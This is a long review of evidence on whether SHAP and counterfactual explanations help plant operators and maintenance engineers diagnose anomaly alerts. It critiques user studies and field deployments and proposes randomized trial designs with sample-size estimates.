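Four of the five operators said the two explanations together helped them understand why the model made its predictions. When asked which helped them find what to adjust, three chose the counterfactuals and one chose both. All five rated their understanding of the importance scores 6 out of 7, and four gave their understanding of the counterfactuals the same rating.

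The operators' behavior differed a little from what they said. Some relied mainly on comparisons with the past, and nearly all made heavy use of a panel that plotted current readings against historical ones. They already solve problems this way, so the counterfactuals may have been popular partly because they were familiar. Some operators were dissatisfied when a past period didn't closely match the current readings. They wanted to know when that period had occurred, whether a value came from a sensor or the laboratory, and what else was happening at the time.

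The researchers asked the operators what they would do to prevent similar problems, but didn't check whether those actions would have worked. This matters especially for counterfactuals taken from the past, because a period with good pulp shows which readings occurred together but doesn't show which one to change. The session also included five factual questions, but a facilitator helped with the answers, and the published example ("When was the target value lowest?") only tests whether someone can read the chart.

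The researchers told the operators that the prototype had wrong sensor descriptions and asked them to treat it as a mock-up, but operators can hardly diagnose a process when they can't trust the labels. The study also had only five participants. If four of five prefer the combination, the true share among similar operators could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 99%.

### Predicting a hidden forecast

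A more demanding test is to hide the model's output and ask people to predict it from the explanation. Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*, tried this with 14 control room operators, eight from copper mining and six from pulp production. They covered the forecast with paper and asked each operator to point to where the line would go. The operators could see the sensor readings, the importance of each sensor and the moments the model had weighted most heavily.

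Most operators ignored the explanations when making their predictions. Only two of seven in pulp production and two of six in mining used the importance scores or weights. (These group sizes don't match the six and eight participants, and the paper doesn't explain why.) The four who used them had shown a better understanding of the explanations earlier in the session. The others looked at the sensors they normally watch and predicted where the process was heading. Brorsson and colleagues don't report how accurate the predictions were.

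The operators' approach was sensible, since predicting the process is part of their job. But it reveals a problem with the test. Suppose the question is only whether a value will rise or fall, the model is right 90% of the time, and so is an operator who pays no attention to the model. If their mistakes are unrelated, the operator's answer will match the model's in

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

of cases, which looks like a good understanding of the model. Brorsson and colleagues recommend balancing the hidden forecasts between correct and incorrect ones. In this example, the operator would then match the model only half the time, no better than guessing.

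With an anomaly detector, researchers can avoid the problem by asking engineers about readings that never occurred. In the bearing alert on pump 7, A read 60 °C and B read 75 °C. Researchers could ask whether there would still have been an alert if A had read 72 °C. There would not, as anyone can check by running the detector. An engineer who had seen only the interventional SHAP values, −0.5 for A and 12.0 for B, would probably say yes. One who had seen the counterfactual that raises A would probably answer correctly. This would test the explanation rather than the engineer's knowledge of pumps, though it wouldn't show whether either engineer could find the fault.

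The test showed that the dashboard was missing sensors the mining operators normally rely on. All eight operators had trouble finding the information they needed, but the reason became clear only after several follow-up questions. A plant team could find such gaps much earlier by asking operators which readings they would check for a few past faults.

### Taking importance for cause

Interviews from the same sessions showed that most of the 14 operators didn't understand the importance chart at first glance, although it led them to look at the highest-ranked sensors first. Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that importance scores alone were not enough.

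Operators who knew less about AI often assumed that an important sensor was one that would cause the forecast to change. They normally think of the process in terms of cause and effect, so they were puzzled that the current Kappa value was important for forecasting Kappa. The current value helps the forecast because a slow process tends to stay near its present value, but it makes no sense as a cause of later values.

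More worryingly, most participants wrongly thought that the model adjusted the important variables by itself to improve the result, and a few thought it could change the plant's chemical dosing. Their plants have many automatic controllers that make such adjustments. With an anomaly alert, an engineer who believes the software is already correcting the problem may wait instead of acting. Zhang and colleagues worry about this passivity, and also that operators may be afraid to give feedback if they think it will directly affect the process.

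Some operators also misread a display of the forecast's past accuracy. It showed how often the value had fallen within certain ranges, but they thought the process was supposed to stay within those ranges. Even after the facilitators explained the display, the operators generally didn't use it to judge how much to trust a forecast. The mining model also had inputs that meant nothing to flotation tank operators, such as the day of the month.

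These findings are more useful than the ratings, because even a few people can show that a misunderstanding occurs. They also suggest that a SHAP chart with bearing B at the top will lead some engineers to conclude that B caused the alert, even if a note warns against it. But they come from the same 14 people as the hidden-forecast test, so the two papers don't independently confirm each other. The Boxberg study and both Swedish prototypes also belong to one project, EXPLAIN, and the Swedish papers share several researchers.

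### A comparison with no explanation

All the operators in these studies received explanations, so their performance could not be compared with that of operators who had none. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) included a control group in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*. They asked 236 online participants to estimate house prices with the help of a model. The control group saw only the model's prediction. The other groups also saw SHAP values, a single counterfactual, or an interval counterfactual, which gives a range for each input instead of one value.

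In the first 20 rounds, participants saw a description of a house, the model's prediction and any explanation their group received, and then estimated the true price. The table shows how much each explanation reduced their error compared with the control group, after adjusting for gender, education and age. The unit is approximately one standard deviation of the error, which the researchers had transformed to make it less skewed.

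| Explanation | Reduction in error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | 0.10 | 0.163 |
| Single counterfactual | 0.12 | 0.079 |
| Interval counterfactual | 0.16 | below 0.05 |

Only the interval group did significantly better than the control group. The three explanation groups did not differ significantly from each other, although Röber and colleagues describe intervals as clearly superior to the other explanations. The p-values imply that each estimate has a standard error of about 0.07, so the gap of 0.04 between the two kinds of counterfactual could easily be chance. If the interval estimate is equally uncertain, its p-value is about 0.02, just above the stricter limit of 0.017 that statisticians often use for three comparisons. At most, the table suggests that explanations may help a little and that intervals look at least as good as the alternatives.

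For the next 20 rounds, participants saw only the house when they estimated its true price and the model's prediction. They saw the answers and the explanation afterwards. No group did better than the control group on either estimate. So the interval explanations may have helped people use a prediction they could see, but there was no sign that any explanation had taught them how the model works. Maintenance engineers often need to understand how a detector works, for example to recognise that it always raises an alert when a pump restarts.

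An interval is easy to produce for pump 7. With A at 60 °C, any reading of B between 51 and 69 °C would have avoided the alert. Engineers are used to operating limits, so they would probably find this easier to read than a single value of 69 °C. But they could also easily mistake it for a safe operating range, as the Swedish operators did with the accuracy ranges. The message should describe the range as the readings the detector classifies as normal.

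Estimating house prices is very different from diagnosing bearing faults. Most people have some idea of what makes a house expensive, and these participants could learn from the true price after each of the first 40 rounds, while an engineer may wait weeks to hear what was wrong with a machine. Participants received £1.50 for about 25 minutes of work, plus the chance of a gift card, so some may not have read the explanations closely. The experiment is still more useful than another set of ratings, because it shows that a popular type of explanation can work no better than giving no explanation.

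### More control over the counterfactuals

Several methods let the user decide which readings a counterfactual may change. In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (2026), Kölmel, Becker and colleagues tested whether this control helps people understand a model. Their 64 participants were students in technical subjects in Karlsruhe. Each had 30 minutes to find out how a model classified data with five inputs, named only A to E so that nobody could guess from experience. Only three of the inputs affected the result.

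Everyone could pick from ten examples and generate ten counterfactuals at a time, as often as they liked. In one group the settings were fixed, and in another the software changed them at random each time. Students in the third group had a slider for each input, which they could use to make that input more or less likely to change, or to exclude it.

| Average result | Fixed settings | Random settings | Own settings |
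|---|---|---|---|
| Examples and counterfactual sets viewed | 63 | 99 | 124 |
| Understanding, by test (out of 10) | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Understanding, self-rated (out of 7) | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Satisfaction (out of 7) | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |

Students with sliders explored twice as much as those with fixed settings, but didn't understand the model any better. They found the task harder and more frustrating, and rated their own understanding lower. Kölmel and colleagues suggest that the fixed group may have had an illusion of understanding because it had seen less. This doesn't quite fit the test scores, since the fixed group did as well as the others. The students with sliders may instead have underestimated what they knew. Either way, students' own ratings were a poor measure of who understood the model.

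The study had no group without counterfactuals, but the test results suggest that the students learned something from them. A student who guessed would score about 4.7 out of 10 if the test awarded a point for each of five yes/no judgements about the inputs, and the letters gave the students no other clues. With five inputs and a fairly simple rule, the students may have had little left to learn from the sliders. An engineer with 60 sensors might benefit more from being able to exclude some, or might get confused.

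It seems better for a plant to decide in advance which readings a counterfactual may change, using the list of who can change what, than to put sliders on the alert screen. Engineers responding to an alert at night shouldn't have to learn how the settings work. Those who want to explore could open the controls separately.

### Preference and performance

Preference studies are cheap to run and can include many people. For *An Empirical Investigation of Users’ Assessment of XAI Explanations*, Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues asked 280 online participants in early 2024 to rate explanations of a credit model. Some explanations named the most important features, some gave a counterfactual, and some gave a counterfactual with an "even if" clause. Each mentioned one, two or three features.

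About 75% of participants found the ordinary counterfactuals understandable, compared with about 70% for the other two kinds. The number of features made more difference to whether people thought there was enough detail. About 35% were satisfied with one feature, 50% with two and 60% with three. This is a reason not to make explanations as short as possible, as many counterfactual methods try to do. Many engineers would probably want more detail than the bearing message that names only B.

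But the participants never had to use the explanations for anything. The model was right only 67% of the time, which the researchers considered unimportant because they were studying the explanations. That is reasonable for a study of wording, but people could call an explanation plausible and satisfying when the decision it explained was wrong, and the results would not show it.

Older studies also suggest that people can like an explanation without doing better with it. Röber and colleagues report that people in earlier studies consistently rated single counterfactuals as useful or satisfying, but that objective measures of understanding gave mixed results. Kölmel and colleagues describe an insurance study in which an interactive explanation made people more satisfied but no better at understanding the model. In another experiment they cite, people with interactive explanations did no better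 than the AI on its own, though for some models they found the AI's help more useful.

Asking about preferences can still be useful, because operators won't open a display they dislike, however accurate it is. People with decades of experience also know which parts of their work are slow, and the complaint at Boxberg about looking up limits by hand is probably more reliable than any result from a short test. A plant team can use ratings to learn whether operators can read a screen and might use it, but not whether SHAP or a counterfactual leads to the right bearing. The studies at Boxberg and in Sweden are sometimes easy to misread as showing the latter.

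### When the alert or its explanation is wrong

Operators can over-rely on a system by following it when it is wrong, or under-rely on it by ignoring it when it is right. Much of the interest in explaining AI to operators comes from concern about under-reliance. The EXPLAIN guidebook, for example, warns that operators may hesitate to rely on systems they can't understand. But an explanation that makes people follow every alert would replace under-reliance with over-reliance.

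Suppose that engineers receive 100 alerts, of which 70 are real and 30 are false. These numbers are invented:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts acted on (out of 70) | 56 | 66 |
| False alerts acted on (out of 30) | 12 | 27 |
| All alerts acted on | 68 | 93 |
| Correct decisions (out of 100) | 74 | 69 |

If a study counted only how often engineers followed the detector, the explanation would seem to have greatly increased their trust, even though it had made their decisions worse.

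Röber and colleagues measured reliance in a similar way. In the last part of their experiment, participants chose 30 times between letting the model predict the price and predicting it themselves. When participants had the full description of the house, the interval group chose the model significantly more often than the control group, but the SHAP and single-counterfactual groups did not. When the researchers hid three of the ten features, every group chose the model more than half the time, and the explanations made no significant difference.

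People generally made larger errors when they relied on their own judgment, so choosing the model more often was probably the right decision on average. But when the model is usually the better choice, an explanation that is merely persuasive looks as good as one that helps people judge. Röber and colleagues didn't vary the model's accuracy or the quality of the explanations, and they acknowledge that a study would have to vary accuracy to show whether the extra trust was justified.

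In the Swedish interviews, Zhang and colleagues found that trust could grow when an explanation featured the variables that operators consider essential. They see this as a good basis for judging predictions, even if the model relies on other variables. This seems risky. If the chart names the sensors an operator expects but the model used others, the operator will feel falsely reassured and could trust the model more than it deserves. It would be safer to keep the explanation faithful to the model and show the operator's usual sensors next to it as extra readings.

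False alerts get SHAP values and valid counterfactuals just as real ones do, so a neat explanation could also mislead an engineer into thinking a false alert is real.

The other dangerous case is a real alert with a misleading explanation, such as a SHAP chart that points to bearing B when sensor A is stuck. An engineer who might otherwise have compared both bearings first may go straight to B. The explanation does harm even though the detector was right, so a study that varied only the detector's accuracy would miss it.

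A high mental workload may make over-reliance worse. Kölmel and colleagues cite earlier research that links the two, but their own experiment can't confirm the link because the students in it didn't have to decide whether to trust the model. Still, engineers handling several alerts at once have good reason to accept the first plausible answer, and a complicated explanation screen could make them more likely to do so.

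### Measuring diagnoses in a plant

A plant could test most of this with its own alerts. The cases should include real faults that the explanation located correctly, real faults that it attributed to the wrong part, and false alarms. Each engineer would judge half the cases with the explanation and half without, and a second group would have the halves swapped, so that differences between engineers or cases aren't mistaken for an effect of the explanation. The cases could come from another site or from before the engineers joined, so that they don't remember the answers.

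The engineers without the explanation should still have a good screen that shows the readings, their normal ranges and the related alarms. Otherwise the trial would mostly measure the benefit of not having to search for information, which the Boxberg operators have already described. Engineers would write down whether they would act on the alert and what they would check first. The team would then score both answers against the maintenance records, and record the time taken and each engineer's confidence.

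Suppose engineers choose the right first check for 60% of alerts without the explanation and 75% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about 150 decisions with the explanation and 150 without. Fifteen engineers with 20 alerts each would provide enough decisions, if those decisions are roughly independent. Five engineers with 20 alerts each would be enough to detect a rise from 60% to about 84%. Scoring the decisions is therefore still worthwhile when few experts are available, though the results are likely to be uncertain.

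A trial needs more false alarms than a team might expect. If only five of the 20 alerts are false, 15 engineers make about 37 decisions on false alarms with the explanation and 37 without. With so few decisions, the trial would reliably detect only a very large increase in over-reliance, such as engineers acting on 70% of false alarms instead of 40%. Making half the cases false alarms or misleading explanations would help. The team would then need to report each kind of case separately, because the overall average would no longer match what engineers see at work.

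Simulators are another source of cases. The operators in the Boxberg study were at a training centre with a simulator of their plant, where an instructor can presumably introduce a fault and know what caused it. Testing operators there for an hour on a few known faults, some with deliberately misleading explanations, would show more about over-reliance than 15-minute interviews.

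## What field deployments and plant data show

Reports of explained alerts on real equipment provide three levels of evidence. In the first, researchers run a method offline on readings a plant has already recorded. This can show whether the method would have raised an alert in time and whether its explanation matches the repair record, but not how an engineer would have used the explanation. In the second, maintenance staff use the explanations in a pilot, which can show how many alerts led to action. In the third, staff use the system routinely and record repairs, call-outs and downtime. Measuring what the explanations contributed still requires comparable alerts without them.

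Most published work is at the first level. Google's pilot on building equipment comes closest to the third, and it reports one outcome figure.

### Recorded data from cooling units and trucks

Holly, Heel and colleagues worked with Hauser, a refrigeration company in Linz, on *Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection and Explained Fault Localization in Industrial Cooling Systems* (2022). They had 18 months of readings from 34 sensors on one cooling system and tested an autoencoder on the last eight months. For each alert, they ranked the sensors by reconstruction error instead of using SHAP. A table compiled by three maintenance experts then linked each sensor to a component and a type of failure.

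Nobody had recorded damage and outages systematically, so the researchers based the paper's "ground truth" labels on limits for each signal rather than on repairs. They set these limits using expert knowledge or the signal's usual range, and labelled a ten-minute window anomalous if at least 10 of 37 signals were outside their limits throughout. Measured against these labels, the better of two versions of the autoencoder had a precision of 0.66, a recall of 0.49 and an F1 score of 0.56. These figures are hard to interpret because an autoencoder is supposed to find unusual combinations of signals that separate limits miss, and here every such find counts as a false alarm.

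The paper doesn't report how often the method found the faulty part. It shows the ranking for two anomalies, and sensor 14 comes first in both, with 49% and 32% of the error. That sensor belongs to component 1, which accounts for at least 58% of the error in one case and 75% in the other. The log files confirm that the main anomaly happened, but the paper doesn't report which part, if any, was repaired. Holly and colleagues emphasise the consistency of the localisation, but a fixed note naming component 1 would have been just as consistent, and that component has at least seven of the sensors.

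In *Explainable anomaly detection framework for predictive maintenance in manufacturing systems*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2022) combined SHAP with anomaly detectors on data from a real chemical process. They report early signs of trouble and "significant causes" for each shutdown the system detected. SHAP can show which readings raised the anomaly score before a shutdown, but establishing that those readings were causes would require comparing them with what engineers found afterwards.

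A larger study, *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X* (Dimidov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026), used records from 33,641 Scania trucks to predict how close an unnamed engine component was to failure. Its model is a classifier trained on known failures rather than an anomaly detector. It sorts trucks into five classes, from healthy to about to fail.

In the test, the model assigned the most urgent class to 51 of the 60 trucks that were about to fail and to 2,928 of the 4,903 healthy trucks. A fleet manager who called in every truck in that class would therefore inspect about 60 for each one that was about to fail.

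The model scored 37,733, where lower is better. It still beat the earlier results listed in the paper, because the scoring system adds 10 penalty points for calling in a healthy truck and up to 500 for missing a failure. Putting every truck in the most urgent class would score 49,671, the same score the paper lists for one of the earlier methods. Dimidov and colleagues acknowledge that so many false alarms turn predictive maintenance into something like a fixed schedule.

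They present SHAP plots as a way for engineers and fleet managers to understand each recommendation, but didn't test them with either group or compare the plots with repairs. Most inputs have anonymous names such as "397_31", so a mechanic couldn't use the plots to decide where to look.

Time is the most influential input, and shorter times push the prediction towards imminent failure, which is odd for a component that wears out. One possible reason is that the training data keep only each truck's last record. If a failed truck's records stop at the repair and a healthy truck's continue to the end of the study, a short history is itself a sign of failure. The SHAP values would then reflect how the researchers collected the data rather than how the component wears. The plots alone can't confirm this.

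### A label made from the model's own input

A dairy study shows how an explanation can look excellent yet contain no information about faults. In *On Utilization of Edge-AI for condition monitoring towards predictive maintenance*, Mhapsekar, O'Shea and colleagues (2026) put a vibration sensor on a rotary valve in an Irish pilot plant. They recorded a valve at the end of its service life and its new replacement, collecting 1,287 records to train and test their models.

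No established test exists for when such a valve is worn, so the researchers combined the vibration along three axes into one overall strength and labelled every record at or below 0.5 as anomalous. The median strength was 0.508, so this rule labelled 45% of the records anomalous. The researchers then gave the models the overall strength as an input.

Two of the models classified all 258 test records correctly. One was an explainable boosting machine (EBM), which adds up a separate score for each input, so it can show how each input affects the result. The researchers used the other only to calculate SHAP values as a cross-check. In the explanations, overall strength was the deciding input, and the EBM's score for it changed sign at about 0.5.

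All of this follows from the labelling rule, even the order of the less important inputs, since the Z axis supplies on average 54% of the squared strength, the Y axis 36% and the X axis 10%. It looks convincing because the models had not seen the test records, vibration is a plausible sign of wear, and the explanation is simple enough for a technician to check.

If the researchers had instead labelled every record above 0.5 anomalous, the models could have scored just as well, with the same inputs ranked highest and their signs reversed. The rule also ignores which valve a record came from, so two healthy valves with the same spread of vibration would have produced equally good accuracy and equally neat explanations.

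The same thing would happen on pump 7 if someone labelled every reading with bearing B above 70 °C as a fault and trained a model on those labels with B's temperature as an input. SHAP would attribute each "fault" to B, even if B's sensor was reading too high.

Mhapsekar and colleagues acknowledge that the models' accuracy follows from how they built the label, and that the results don't amount to predicting failures. They also found that clustering methods, which don't use the label, picked out rare records with very strong vibration, whereas the label marks weak vibration as anomalous.

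A reader can check for this problem by finding out whether someone who examined the machine assigned the labels. If the labels came from a rule, the researchers should remove every input the rule used and measure accuracy again. In the dairy study, removing overall strength wouldn't be enough, because a model can calculate it from the three axes.

The study reports a real maintenance decision. The plant used to replace the valve every year regardless of its condition, and information from the monitoring system supported keeping it in service a few months longer. But this was one valve, and the paper credits the system's condition information in general. That could mean the comparison between the old and new valves, which doesn't need SHAP values. On one axis, for example, an isolation forest flagged 249 anomalies for the old valve, 6 for the new one, and 14 for the new one after three months.

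### Three faults on a Porto train

Data from the Porto metro have better labels. *A Benchmark dataset for predictive maintenance* (Veloso, 2022) describes recordings from a train's compressed-air unit, with faults taken from the company's maintenance reports. The train can't run without this unit and has no spare.

*An Explainable Machine Learning Framework for Railway Predictive Maintenance using Data Streams* (2025) uses 606,424 records of 16 signals, but they cover only three faults: two air leaks and one oil leak. The best model identified the state of the unit with 99.62% accuracy.

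That figure is less impressive than it seems. The test gives the model the correct label for each record immediately after its prediction, which nobody would do every minute in service, and the next record is usually almost the same. The researchers kept one record in 50, or about 12,100, and the correct label changes only six times in that series. A rule that always repeated the previous label would be right about 99.95% of the time.

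The explanations in this study are sentences and charts based on the model's decision trees. The software lists the readings that most often exceeded a limit on the way to a decision. It ignores conditions where a reading was below a limit, so it could leave out the low pressure an engineer might expect from an air leak.

Other researchers derived rules from related recordings. *Interpretable Rules for Online Failure Prediction* (2025) turns an autoencoder's output into rules that describe each of two failures separately or both together. *A Neuro-Symbolic Explainer for Rare Events* (2024) also uses data from a single compressor unit, with air and oil leaks confirmed by maintenance reports. Rules like these are easy to read, but many different rules can separate two or three failures from normal operation. Testing the rules on more failures would show which ones still hold. These studies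 also don't measure whether the rules helped Porto's maintenance staff diagnose anything faster.

### Technician calls from Google's buildings

*Interpretable, Multidimensional, Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Negative Sampling* (Sipple, 2020) describes the most informative pilot, which took place at Google. The system monitored more than 15,000 climate-control devices and power meters in 145 office buildings in the San Francisco Bay Area. Each device reported between 4 and 20 measurements every five to ten minutes. The software grouped similar devices, trained a detector for each group and put devices that stayed anomalous on a ranked list.

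For each anomaly, technicians received an attribution from Integrated Gradients, which compared the readings with the nearest normal ones in the training data. The facilities team reviewed the anomalies every day and decided which ones needed a technician. More than 44% of the anomalies led to a technician call. The problems found included stuck dampers, failing sensors, poorly ventilated areas and units too small for their rooms. Most of the anomalies that needed no action came from unusual spaces, such as laboratories and unoccupied areas.

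This is good evidence that the list was useful. Failures in 145 buildings vary much more than those on one test rig, and the people deciding whether to call a technician were doing their normal job. Sipple also writes that fixed-rule detectors had produced an intolerable number of false alarms.

The 44% figure is much weaker evidence about the explanations, because it depends on the detector, the reviewers and the explanations together. It could rise because the detector improved, but also because reviewers trusted a persuasive chart and sent technicians to healthy equipment. The paper doesn't report how many anomalies there were, how many calls confirmed a fault, how long diagnosis took or whether downtime fell. It also doesn't include a comparison group of technicians who received the same list without attributions.

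Sipple suggests that an anomaly attributed to one measurement usually means a broken sensor, while one attributed to several measurements points to a mechanical fault. This may be a useful rule of thumb for ventilation units, but the paper doesn't test it. The rule would fail on pump 7, because an overheating bearing B and a stuck sensor A produce the same readings and therefore the same attribution.

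Two years later, Sipple and Youssef still called it a hypothesis that explanations reduce the work of handling anomalies. Their comparison with completed repairs didn't test that hypothesis either, because it didn't measure the technicians' time.

Google's system also comes close to showing counterfactuals to maintenance staff. The nearest normal readings work like a complete counterfactual taken from the past, and Sipple found them a useful guide to what each measurement should have been. The paper's example charts show these values next to the actual readings, though it isn't clear whether technicians saw them in the pilot. Clearer cases in the field are hard to find. Cummins and colleagues proposed counterfactuals for maintainers but used data from a test rig, and the Swedish pulp mill operators saw counterfactuals in a prototype during interviews.

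### Launched products without outcome figures

The EXPLAIN project, which produced the Boxberg and Swedish prototypes, has gone further towards commercial use. ITEA, the European programme that supported the project, reports in its summary *Human-centric, explainable AI for process industries* that four prototypes reached technology readiness level 6 or higher. They cover anomaly detection, vibration monitoring, visual inspection of products, and support for operators of froth flotation, a process that separates minerals from ore.

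Technology readiness levels measure how mature a technology is, from 1 for basic principles to 9 for a system proven in normal operation. Level 6 means that developers have demonstrated the technology in a realistic environment. A prototype can reach that level without reducing downtime or improving anyone's diagnoses.

One partner, Viking Analytics, has launched its vibration monitor commercially. ITEA says it helps users understand how machines behave and decide which need attention first. Another partner, Prodrive, uses the inspection tool internally and reportedly saves time and money, but that tool checks products rather than machines. The German partners have decided to begin a pilot to turn their work into a product.

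ITEA's summary contains no figures for alerts, confirmed faults, diagnosis times, call-outs or downtime, and no comparison with users who lacked explanations. Customers may well find the vibration monitor valuable, but its sales would reflect the whole product, including its detector and charts, and would not show how much the explanations add.

The IBM system that O'Donncha and colleagues developed is also in early use, inside maintenance software that companies already have. The system revises or withholds conclusions that the records don't support, but the evaluation doesn't measure whether it reduces failures or needless repairs.

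Supercomputer operators face a similar problem when monitoring thousands of computers. *Prodigy* (Aksar, Sencan and colleagues, 2023) presents an anomaly detector for supercomputers in regular use. *INSIGHT-HPC* (2026) describes the detector as one of the strongest earlier systems for detecting and explaining anomalies, because it analyzes both individual computing jobs and individual machines for operators. The paper also notes that explanations in this field are often limited.

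The work already described doesn't provide the missing field evidence for wind farms and steel mills, because Pashami and colleagues use their wind turbine only as an illustration and the cold-rolling comparison uses a simulated mill.

### When a better detector gets the credit

Companies usually install a new detector and its explanations together. If call-outs then fall, the detector alone could have caused the whole improvement.

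Suppose a plant replaces its old detector with a better one that also shows SHAP values. The figures below are invented monthly counts of needless call-outs.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Old detector | 70 | 63 |
| New detector | 20 | 18 |

Plant staff see only two of these four numbers, 70 needless call-outs before the change and 18 after it. The new detector alone would have prevented 50 of the 52 call-outs avoided, but a report could still truthfully state that "explainable anomaly detection" cut needless call-outs by 74%.

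Average diagnosis times can mislead in the same way. Suppose that confirming a real fault takes one hour, while ruling out a false alarm takes three because the engineer has to check everything. The old detector raises 30 real and 70 false alerts, averaging 2.4 hours each. The new one raises the same 30 real alerts but only 20 false ones, so the average falls 25%, to 1.8 hours. Engineers appear to have become faster, but each kind of alert still takes them as long as before.

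Comparing the years before and after a plant buys monitoring software also captures effects other than the software's. Plants often buy it after a bad year, and the next year would probably have been better anyway. The software may also come with extra training, new sensors or a manager who follows up every alert.

Comparing alerts whose explanations engineers opened with alerts whose explanations they didn't open doesn't reliably show whether explanations help. Engineers may open explanations mainly for difficult alerts, which would make the explanations seem to slow them down, or mainly when they have time to spare, which would make the explanations seem to help.

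### A field trial with the same detector

Keeping the detector fixed and varying only the explanation separates the two effects. This is easy with SHAP and counterfactuals because adding them doesn't change which alerts the detector raises. The test on stored cases described in the previous section can show whether engineers choose the right first check. A trial on live alerts can also measure what happens to the machines.

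The plant could first run the explanations for a few months without showing them to anyone. Engineers would handle alerts as usual, and the team would compare the hidden explanations with what the engineers found. This costs little and covers false alarms as well as real faults. If the explanations often point to the wrong part, the team can fix them before they mislead anyone.

In the trial, the software would randomly show or withhold an explanation. It should randomize once per episode, meaning all the alerts from one machine until someone resolves the problem. If it randomized each alert separately, an engineer could see the explanation at 14:20 and then be counted as working without it at 14:30.

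As in the test on stored cases, both groups should see the same screen except for the explanation. If there are enough episodes, a third group should see the simple one-sensor check instead of SHAP.

Engineers would record their first check and when they confirmed a cause. Someone who doesn't know which group an episode was in should then decide from the repair record whether the call-out was needed. The team should count every episode in its original group, even if the engineer never opened the explanation, because the result should reflect that unopened explanations have no benefit in practice.

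Dismissed alerts also need follow-up. Otherwise, an explanation that leads engineers to dismiss more alerts, including real ones, would look like a success because it reduces needless call-outs. The team could inspect a random tenth of the dismissed episodes and check whether any machines in the rest failed within, say, two months.

The plant may not want to withhold explanations for machines that could injure someone. For those machines, engineers in the control group could open the explanations after writing down their first check. The trial could still compare first checks fairly, but it would probably underestimate any effect on the time to diagnosis.

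The number of episodes needed depends heavily on the outcome. The table uses invented results to show how many independent episodes would give an 80% chance of detecting each difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Outcome | Without explanation | With explanation | Episodes in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to a confirmed cause (standard deviation 3 hours) | 4 hours | 3 hours | 140 |
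| Episodes with a needless call-out | 30% | 20% | 290 |
| Episodes that end in an unplanned stop | 5% | 4% | 6,700 |

A plant with ten episodes a week could measure the effect on needless call-outs in a little over a year. Measuring the effect on unplanned stops would take about 26 years, so a trial of that effect would have to include many plants or a very large fleet. A single plant should choose diagnosis time or needless call-outs as its main outcome before the trial starts. If it chooses from several outcomes afterwards, one may well look better by chance.
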